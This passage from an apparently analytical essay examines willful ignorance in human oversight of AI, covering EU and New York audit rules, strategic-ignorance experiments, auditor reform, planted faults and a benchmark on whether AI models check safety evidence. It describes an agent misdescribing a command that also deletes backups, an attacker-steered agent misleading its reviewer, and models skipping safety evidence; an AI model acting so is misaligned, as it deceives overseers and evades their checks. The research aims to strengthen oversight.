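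That wording resembles a constructive knowledge standard, because a deployer can have a reason to consider something without having considered it. The duty to report a serious incident starts only when the deployer has "identified" one. A company that investigates a complaint and finds a serious incident must therefore report it immediately, while one that leaves the complaint unread does not yet have that duty. The second company may be breaching its duty to monitor, but a regulator would have to discover the breach before acting on it.

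A bank's AI system is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, but a chatbot that only answers questions about loans may not be. Even for a high-risk system, the bank satisfies the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so those rules determine how closely anyone has to monitor the system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Companies have a reason to launch early, because a type of system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay in use without meeting the requirements until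 its design changes significantly.

The amendments left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but they let the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU product rules protect people equally well (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law). They also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

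Even when the duties apply, a company may be able to satisfy them only on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that some teams point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what should make her intervene, whom she should tell, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A regulator could use those records to see whether an overseer had ignored a signal that should have made her act, whereas the system's own logs would mainly show what the AI did.

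Assigning the duty to a named person can also be unfair. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that UK and EU law concentrates on certain ways of involving people and can make scapegoats of them. They distinguish people who work with an AI throughout a task from those who can only accept its result or stop it, such as a driver who can follow a suggested route or ignore it. People in the second group have little influence on the result but are easy to blame for it. The requirement to give overseers authority and support should help, as long as regulators check that overseers have both.

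### Making the information public

Lawmakers can also make information hard to miss by requiring companies to publish it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, does this for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that they use the tool.

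The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law doesn't forbid using a tool with a low ratio, so the audit affects employers mainly through how other people respond to the published figure.

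For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since many may not have used a tool that the law covers. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly: the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, outweigh every other factor or overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

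Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools are reasonably fair, or perhaps mainly employers with good results decided that the law covered them. An employer that had its tool tested privately and found a ratio of 0.7 could conclude that its recruiters, not the tool, make the decisions, so the law doesn't apply. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation, though violations can accumulate daily. Publishing the ratio, by contrast, could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

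For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the audits. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors.

The definition may even encourage nominal human oversight. An employer can avoid the audit by having a recruiter look at each candidate and treat the tool's score as one factor among several. This exemption makes sense if she reads the applications carefully, but if she follows the score nearly every time, her involvement only makes the tool's bias harder to discover.

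The city did not look very hard for violations either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

A better law could require employers that use hiring software to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why they don't need one. Employers could still interpret the definition in their own favor, but they would have to do so publicly, and an investigator could compare their reasons with how recruiters use the tool.

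### Whether liability discourages testing

A common objection to tougher rules is that companies will test less, because written results could be used against them in court. This objection is strongest against rules that tie liability to what a company knows. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that choose how much to learn about their products. Where firms are not liable for harm, or are liable only for negligence, they learn less if they must disclose what they find, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad results. Under strict liability, a disclosure rule makes no difference, since the firm pays for the harm either way. But the model leaves out Wagner's problem. If victims can't prove causation without the firm's own tests, the firm may still pay less by not testing.

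Another answer is to protect companies that look for faults and correct them. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already does this for lenders. Regulators and rejected applicants generally can't obtain the results of a lender's voluntary test for discrimination, or use them against it. The lender must correct any likely violation that the test reveals, and it loses the protection if it uses the results in its own defence. The test must also produce information that the lender couldn't get from its existing records. The Act therefore wouldn't protect a bank that analysed its past loans for bias, which is probably the most obvious way to check a lending AI. It might protect a bank that tested the system with pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for gender.

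This kind of secrecy can hurt a woman who was wrongly refused a loan, because she may need those results to prove her case. A regulator can instead reduce the penalty without hiding the facts. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces some fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. People harmed by those companies can still sue.

Evidence on the agency's policy suggests that leniency works best alongside enforcement. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they received immunity for what they reported. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that most of the violations companies reported were minor, often failures to keep records or file reports. Companies may have found few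 serious violations, or may have preferred not to look for them.

Article 4a, added by the EU's 2026 amendments, lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems. This makes it harder for a company to claim that privacy law prevented it from checking, but the article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

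Under American credit rules, a lender that tests for bias and corrects what it finds can keep the results private. The protection doesn't cover whether the lender ran a test, when it did so or what method it used, so it can't be used to hide that the lender never tested.

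## Trials of defaults, prompts and observers

Without waiting for new laws, an employer can try to get its overseers to look by changing the form they use to approve a system or by letting someone else see the same report. Researchers have tested both kinds of change, mostly on players of the hidden-information game and sometimes on people working with an AI.

### What happens if the overseer does nothing

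In the usual game, choosers who do nothing don't learn the other person's payoffs. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied this default. When choosers had to click to learn the payoffs, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either to learn the payoffs or to decline, 25% stayed ignorant. When they learned the payoffs unless they clicked to stay ignorant, only 3% stayed ignorant.

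An approval form with the test report attached resembles the version in which 45% stayed ignorant, because the bank manager can approve the launch without opening the attachment. A form that forced a choice would make her click either "show me the results" or "continue without seeing the results". A form that showed the results by default would open with the main finding, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong interest rate in 6 of 200 test conversations, and she would have to click to hide it.

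A forced choice could work by alerting people who had missed the button, or by removing an excuse, since someone who has clicked "continue without seeing" can hardly tell herself that she overlooked the report. Attention probably explains much of the drop from 45% to 25%, because a forced choice cut skipping by more than half even in the version of Exley and Kessler's game where nobody needed an excuse. The further drop to 3% suggests that many people who decline information when asked don't mind it enough to refuse it when it is already coming. This is consistent with the envelope game, in which a few cents changed many people's decisions.

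A forced choice doesn't always work this well, since about half of the choosers in Larson and Capra's small folder experiment still stayed ignorant.

Screen layout can matter as much as the default. In 2022 a team led by Karine Nyborg of the University of Oslo tried to reproduce the original game online. A separate screen asked choosers whether they wanted to see the payoffs before they chose between A and B. Choosers who could avoid the information were somewhat more selfish than those who had it from the start, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022), the trial's entry in a public registry, records it as a failed replication with 116 pairs of participants. About half of the recruits dropped out before the experiment began.

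The team then put both decisions on one screen, added attention checks and switched to other software, and the usual result appeared. When the team compared the two layouts directly, separate screens cut the share of participants who stayed ignorant by more than half. But Grossman and Hua report that in Grossman's earlier work, ignorance was nearly as common with one screen as with two. They say researchers still don't know whether layout works through effort, attention or the prominence of the choice.

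*Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), the team's revised research plan, describes how the researchers tried to get people to stay ignorant. They avoided presenting the information as something to decide about, drew no more attention to it than necessary, and kept the instructions so short that understanding them took slight effort. In pilot studies, such details had raised the share of people who stayed ignorant from almost none to a majority. A designer of approval forms could do the opposite by asking about the report on a separate page, before the page with the approve button, and saying plainly what the report covers.

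### Showing people the AI's faults

The payoffs in these games are a few numbers, which people understand as soon as they see them. A test report or an explanation of an AI's reasoning takes more work to understand, so showing it by default may have less effect.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed participants explanations without waiting for them to ask. The 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from American court data. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers generated the recommendations and charts themselves, and made the recommendations correct half the time.

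Daish and colleagues measured each participant's racial bias as the absolute difference between the participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the recommendation and 11 with the chart as well. They conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and a gap measured this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a participant treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time, about the average in the study. If she judges only four candidates from each group, she will often get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. Over many participants like her, luck alone would produce average gaps of about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with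 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions. Still, the observed gaps are so close to what luck would produce that the study is weak evidence that the charts reduced bias.

The charts didn't clearly make people more independent of the AI either. Participants agreed with its recommendation 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated the version with the chart as harder to use.

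Tian Lu's field experiment with loan officers had more encouraging results. Lu told ASU News that he varied whether the officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Those who saw them did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. They disagreed mainly when the recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors, as a high-risk rating might if most of the facts listed about the applicant were reassuring. These corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of risky loans.

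Lu gave no figures in the interview, so the size of the improvement is unclear. He said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that officers made worse decisions when they disagreed with it too often. A bank that simply told its staff to challenge the AI more would therefore risk losing accuracy. The improvement seems to have come from a specific sign that something was wrong with a particular case.

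Lu's officers received the factors automatically, while participants in Chan's loan study had to ask for an explanation, and more than half didn't. Together, the experiments suggest that a bank should show the factors by default, though neither compared showing them automatically with providing them on request. A direct test would show some officers the explanation automatically and give others a button to open it, then compare the decisions of everyone in each group, including those who never pressed the button.

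### Prompts to think first

An employer can also use cognitive forcing, which makes the overseer record her own decision before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, in its summary of earlier research with people, that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, except when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

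*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can take up scarce time, "become ceremonial", or make people more committed to a mistaken first view.

For an approver, the nearest equivalent is deciding in advance which test results would stop the launch. The bank manager could write these down in spring, when nobody is waiting for her, and a colleague could apply them to the report in autumn. This might help, because fewer of Grossman and van der Weele's participants stayed ignorant once they had committed to a decision for each possible game. But the criteria have to bind her, because if she can still waive them on Friday, she might have to choose between the launch and her conscience after reading the report.

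A prompt should require extra effort to accept the AI's answer, not to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason only from reviewers who overrule the AI will therefore probably discourage corrections, including some that the employer needs.

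Warnings are a simpler kind of prompt. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report from three experiments set in a medical context that warning people about an AI's errors and biases helped keep them from adopting those biases. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) go further and propose "reflection machines", tools that add some friction so that operators think critically about the AI's advice. Both warnings and reflection machines address misplaced trust rather than willful ignorance.

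The wording of a prompt could make an overseer less willing to look. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis of the hidden-information game, suggests in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that strong moral language threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to avoid information. She recommends making the ethical option the default and encouraging people to feel good about doing right rather than guilty about what they failed to do.

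Vu says this idea needs more systematic testing, and a moral appeal might still persuade people who were merely careless. But an approver who reads "customers could lose their homes if you miss a fault" has more reason to dread the report than one who reads "the results take four minutes to read". An employer could randomly assign the two messages and count how many people in each group open the report.

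### Colleagues who can tell her anyway

An overseer can decline a prompt to look, but may not be free to decline when a colleague already has the information. *Unwillingly Informed* (Grossman, Hua and colleagues, 2025) added a person who already had the information to the hidden-information game, in the later stage of the project that began with the failed replication.

Choosers first picked A or B or asked to see the payoffs, on one screen. They then learned that a third participant had decided whether people who hadn't asked should see the payoffs anyway. If the third participant had said yes, the payoffs appeared and the chooser could change her decision. Almost half of the choosers avoided the information but still received it. According to the registry entry for *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders*, most of them then changed their decision to benefit the other person,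 even at a cost to themselves.

This doesn't prove that they avoided the information on purpose, since someone who had overlooked the button would also change her mind on seeing the numbers. The result is still useful to an employer. If the bank manager doesn't open the report, allowing a tester to send her the main finding may change her decision, whatever her reason for not reading it.

Knowing that someone else might reveal the information has a less consistent effect on whether people look. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* describes an earlier experiment, by Lind and colleagues (2019), in which a charity received the money. Without a third party, 78% of choosers asked for the information. When they knew another person might impose it on them, 94% did. Grossman and colleagues found no such effect. Both experiments put the information choice on a separate screen,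 so there may have been little avoidance for a third party to prevent.

Informers also need protection from the people they inform. In one version, Grossman and colleagues let choosers give the informer a bonus. Most did, but those who had received unwelcome news against their will were more likely to withhold the bonus. An approver who helps decide her testers' pay could teach them to keep quiet, even if she never asks them to.

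Some informers would speak up regardless. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which most third parties passed on or held back inconvenient information according to their own preferences, although some gave the decision-maker what she wanted. Informers had to pay 10 pence to send the information. About 40% paid when the decision-maker was about to cost a charity 50 pence, and 72% paid when the charity stood to lose £2.50. Neither a request not to be told nor the decision-maker's power to cancel the informer's bonus made a significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because a tester could lose a career, which is worth much more than the bonus.

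### Choosing one's own adviser

A decision-maker who can't silence an informer may still be able to pick another. Soraperra, van der Weele and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The social construction of ignorance*, with advisers who knew things that decision-makers didn't.

*Shooting the Messenger?* (Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design. The 322 participants, mostly students in Lyon, played in groups of three advisers and four decision-makers. A decision-maker could take €9 or €15, and one of these options, chosen at random, would cancel a €15 donation to a charity for very poor families. The adviser usually knew which one, and could either pass this on with a picture of someone the charity might help or send a picture of a cute animal instead. Advisers earned €10 for every decision-maker matched with them. In half of the sessions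 the computer matched advisers and decision-makers at random. In the other half, decision-makers chose an adviser in each of 25 rounds, after seeing what each adviser had sent before.

Advisers suppressed almost 30% of the inconvenient information. About a third of decision-makers avoided advisers who passed it on and ended up with ones who sent animals instead. Overall, people made more selfish decisions when they depended on advisers than when they could choose the information themselves. Some of that increase may come from the design, because advisers lacked the information a fifth of the time. If they had it in 80% of cases and passed it on in 70% of those, it reached decision-makers in only 56% of cases.

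Letting decision-makers choose their advisers had opposite effects on selfish and altruistic people. Selfish people stayed ignorant more often and donated less, while altruistic people sought out informative advisers and gave more. An AI company that lets each product team hire its own outside evaluator would probably see both patterns. Assigning evaluators at random would stop a reluctant team from picking one who withholds findings, but it would also give some conscientious teams such an evaluator. The company would do better to assign the evaluators and require them to report everything they find.

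### Observers who can punish

Punishment deters people from staying ignorant only if the punisher looks at what they did. In an experiment by Robert Stüber, an economist at the WZB research centre in Berlin, a third party could punish someone for dividing money selfishly but didn't automatically learn how they had divided it. A substantial share of the third parties chose not to find out and not to punish, which significantly reduced punishment. Participants did not consider this choice inappropriate. The people dividing the money became more selfish only when the researcher explicitly told them that the third parties' ignorance reduced punishment.

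A bank's audit committee could fail in the same way. It may have the right to ask which reports the manager read but never use it, and she will notice after a few launches without questions. Before each launch, automatically sending the committee a summary of the reports she hasn't read would use the same default that worked on Grossman's choosers.

Disapproval without a penalty may be too weak to matter. AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial*, a news release on the 20-country experiment described earlier, says that shame about what others might think had little effect on behaviour. But those participants were strangers, and shame may affect an overseer more because she has to keep working with her colleagues.

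Employers usually rely on accountability, meaning that people may have to justify their work to others. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested its effect on automation bias in a study published in 2000. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from trusting an automated aid too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

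Holding people accountable for results is different from holding them accountable for their process, such as what they read and whom they asked. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga asks which of the two produces better judgments. The 2000 study can't answer that because it held people accountable for results. In overseeing AI, accountability for process has a practical advantage. If faults are rare, an approver can skip the report for years before a bad result exposes her, but an employer can check after every launch, even a successful one, what she read before approving it.

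Pressure to justify oneself could also make people reject good advice. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla reason that people who expect more scrutiny examine advice more critically. They designed an experiment to test whether this makes people penalize an algorithm for known errors more than they would penalize a human adviser. If it does, strict accountability might produce the excessive disagreement that hurt Lu's loan officers.

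Experiments on automation bias may also exaggerate how much accountability could help at work, since people who already care about the result may be less careless to begin with. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, and all four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them.

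### Opening a file without reading it

An overseer who has to account for her process has a reason to leave evidence of it, and opening a file is much easier than reading it. An employer can record whether she opened the file, how long it stayed open, or how she answered a question that required reading it.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The file was opened | The report reached her and she clicked on it | Whether she read a word |
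| How long it was open | She could not have read a long report in a few seconds | Whether she was at her desk |
| An answer from the report | She, or someone helping her, found that fact | Whether she read the rest |

Daish and colleagues' parole experiment shows how much a log of what was displayed can differ from participants' answers about it. Every participant had the bias chart on screen for all 32 decisions in that part of the study, so a log would have shown that the chart was displayed every time. When the researchers asked how biased the AI was, 65% of answers were right, and when they asked which group it treated unfairly, 60% were. If each question had only two possible answers, guessing would have got half of them right. Some of the wrong answers must have come from people who looked at the chart and misread it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a participant ignored the chart.

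Time records are most useful for showing that an overseer had a file open too briefly to have read it, as with approval prompts. A 6,000-word test report takes about 25 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so if the bank manager had it open for 40 seconds, she read the summary at most. Once overseers learn that the employer counts minutes, they can leave files open without reading them, and the records become much less useful.

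A question is harder to evade if the employer writes it well. An overseer who guesses has a one in four chance of getting a question with four possible answers right, but only a one in 64 chance of getting three such questions right. The questions have to change with each report, or colleagues will share the answers. An overseer could also give the report to a chatbot and copy its reply. She might then sincerely believe that she had understood the report. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding while they learned the least. Asking her to confirm that she has "read and understood" the results would therefore not reveal whether she had understood them.

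The content of the question matters most when an overseer is willfully ignorant. A manager who wants to keep an excuse can open a chatbot's test results, leave the file open and look up the number of tests without learning which ones failed. If the form instead asks what the chatbot told the customer in its worst failure, she can't answer without learning the fact she was avoiding, and her answer proves that she knew it. Someone with no stake in the launch should write the question, since a colleague who also wants the chatbot released may prefer one that she can answer without learning about the failures.

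## Trials of ways to check the checkers

An approver who can answer a question about the worst failure in a test report has read at least part of it. Her answer doesn't show whether she would notice a fault nobody had pointed out, or report one she would rather not have found. To find out, an employer can have someone repeat her checks, or plant a fault and see whether she catches it. The employer can also have software do the checking, but then it needs to know whether the software actually carries out the checks.

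### Auditors whom the factory no longer pays

The strongest field evidence on repeated checks comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under a scheme that began in 1996, many of the state's more polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the board to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories.

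In that half, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited the factories unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter received $700.

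Under the old rules, auditors had been making up many of their numbers. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% were above it when measured again. Factories paid about $480 per audit on average, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors probably never took all the samples. Inventing a reading is fraud, which goes further than willful ignorance, but an auditor who skips the sample also avoids learning how much the factory pollutes.

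Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed half, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks by a third to a half when the researchers cap the highest readings. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution could have been due to chance.

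The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a harsh penalty.

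Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped in the reformed half when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with repeat checks. In 2015 the board extended the reform across the state, using software that assigns auditors at random.

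### An equivalent for AI audits

AI developers have much the same power over their auditors as Gujarat's factories had. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, writes that developers may bring in outside assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce meaningful results. According to Altiorem's summary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most current assessments rely on public information or on limited access that developers control. The paper proposes a more demanding system, with continuous monitoring and safeguards for auditors' independence, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. Fortune (2026) reports that the lowest of the paper's "AI Assurance Levels" resembles the outside testing that laboratories already use.

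Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weaker remedy than removing it. To copy the Gujarat reform, a regulator would collect fees from developers, assign each developer an auditor from an approved list, and pay the auditor an amount that didn't depend on whether the model passed. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, and accurate auditors would earn more.

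Accuracy would be harder to define in AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants at the same places. An AI auditor who improvises may find a danger that the standard tests miss, but she has little reason to improvise if her pay depends on matching the results of a second team that runs only those tests. The second team should therefore also try to reproduce her findings. Both teams could still miss a danger that neither thought to test for.

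Assigning a new auditor every year could also waste effort, because auditors need time to learn how a developer builds and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing. A randomised trial would be difficult with only a handful of leading developers, but a city or state could run one among the hundreds of employers that use hiring software.

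AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also warns against letting developers pick their auditors, but proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would have a reason to look closely because it would lose its own money if it misjudged a risk. It might still have little incentive to publish what it finds, since cyber insurers have sometimes helped to hide forensic evidence.

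### Planted faults

Repeating an audit shows whether the auditor was right, but someone has to do the work twice. Planting a fault avoids this repetition because the employer already knows what the auditor should find. Yin and colleagues' scheme pays reviewers for catching planted faults, and many airports already use such faults to measure how well their security staff perform.

Airport software called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to between 1% and 4% of the bags on a screener's display. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the object was planted. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise have little practice finding them, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many of the planted images.

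Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

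Ranking screeners fairly takes many planted test items. Buser and colleagues found that about 125 per person were enough, on average, for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 214 per person raised this to 80%, the minimum they recommend before a score has consequences for a screener.

It takes fewer planted faults to find out whether a reviewer reads her cases at all. If a careful reader catches 80% of faults, she misses five planted faults in a row with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. An equally skilled reader who reads only half of her cases catches 40%, so she misses all five with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. Five straight misses are strong evidence that a reviewer isn't reading carefully, but an employer that waits for all five before acting will fail to detect about 92% of reviewers who read only half of their cases.

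| Reviewer fails if she misses | Careful readers who fail | Readers of half the cases who fail |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 of 5 planted faults | 0.03% | 8% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 6% | 68% |
| At least 8 of 20 | 3% | 98% |

These figures assume that the planted faults are as easy to catch as the faults behind the 80% figure. If they are subtler, and a careful reader catches only 30% of them, she will miss all five about 17% of the time. An employer should therefore test the planted faults on people it knows are reading carefully before using them to judge anyone else.

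If about 3% of cases contain a planted fault, as at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a reviewer will see twenty planted faults in about 700 cases. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands could review 700 of them in a few days. An approver with four launches a year would need five years to see twenty planted faults, even if every report contained one, and a planted fault might delay a real launch. A second reader is more practical for her.

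The employer also has to make sure a planted fault does no damage if a reviewer misses it. Anthropic did this in its test of dangerous commands by changing only the text on the screen.

### False alarms and familiar plants

A reviewer can catch every planted fault by flagging every output. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 30 planted faults and no real ones, she would also raise 970 false alarms. At ten minutes each, a colleague would need about 160 hours to clear them.

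One remedy is to score each overseer on the percentage of planted faults she catches minus the percentage of sound outputs she flags. Someone who flags everything scores 100 minus 100, or zero, and someone who flags half of the outputs at random also scores zero on average. A careful reader who catches 80% of the faults and flags 5% of the sound outputs scores 75.

Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate such a score, because the airport's system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke a rule about liquids or electronics, so screeners were right to reject them. An employer has a similar problem with AI outputs, since a reviewer who flags an output without a planted fault may have found a real fault. Somebody has to examine the output before counting the flag as a false alarm.

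Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted test cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain visible errors or unrealistic scenes. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object in the bag, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images in which the software had added a weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it had added one to a bag.

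At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the share of planted images that screeners caught rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at their jobs or may have remembered the images, and it isn't possible to separate the two effects with the data. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

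In AI review, an employer could avoid some of this by reusing real mistakes that earlier reviewers caught, as Yin and colleagues suggest. It would have to change the details so that those reviewers didn't recognise them. Occasional covert tests would also help. A security team could submit a harmful change through the usual channels, with a later safeguard to block it if reviewers approved it.

Instant feedback can cause another problem. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees mostly planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no planted image. A reviewer of AI outputs who learned to treat every strange command as a test could make the same mistake.

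### Predicting an action before approving it

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON, combines planted faults with a required prediction. Before approving an AI agent's action, the reviewer must type in plain language what the agent will do. The software then compares her prediction with what the agent actually did, not with the agent's own description.

For example, an agent might say that it is clearing old log files when its command also deletes the backups. An operator who reads only the description will predict that some logs will disappear, and comparing her prediction with the command's actual effect will show that she approved something she hadn't understood. Sabri's planted faults include misleading summaries like this one, hidden changes to settings, and swapped software packages. The design also includes a count of how often operators flag clean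 requests, so flagging everything would not look like good oversight.

Sabri plans to compare these predictions with ordinary approval prompts and with questions the agent writes. An agent under an attacker's control could write questions that steer the operator away from the dangerous part of a command, and the experiment would test whether this happens. The poster's abstract describes the method but gives no results.

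A prediction should make willful ignorance harder, because it records what the operator believed when she approved the action. She could still protect herself with a vague answer such as "runs the script", so the scoring would have to penalise predictions that fit almost any outcome. A wrong prediction can also be an honest mistake, particularly if the prompt shows a script's name but not its contents.

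Typing predictions also takes time. At 15 seconds each, predictions for 100 prompts would take 25 minutes, which could add to the fatigue that makes people approve by reflex. An employer could ask for predictions on only one in twenty prompts, chosen at random, and on any command that could delete data or send it outside the company.

### Checkers that are themselves AI models

Software doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test the automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused only 13.6%. But that checker received each command automatically, and a checker that has to fetch its own evidence may skip that step.

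*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* introduced a benchmark called SAFE in September 2026 to measure how often AI models check safety evidence. Each of four models had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and could first inspect evidence about the system's safety. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. The 900 scenarios varied in how likely and how serious a problem was, how many points were deducted for inspecting, and how the evidence was presented.

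When a named safety report was directly available, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. In 50 selected scenarios where looking created no obligation, deducting 60 points for looking cut the inspection rate from 100% to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3.

Some of this skipping may be sensible. If every problem would cause a failure, inspecting saves 150 points each time it finds one, so giving up 60 points to inspect is worthwhile only when the chance of a problem is above 40%. But the models didn't follow this rule closely. Raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% increased any model's inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Severity mattered much more. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the possible problem was trivial and 89% when it was serious.

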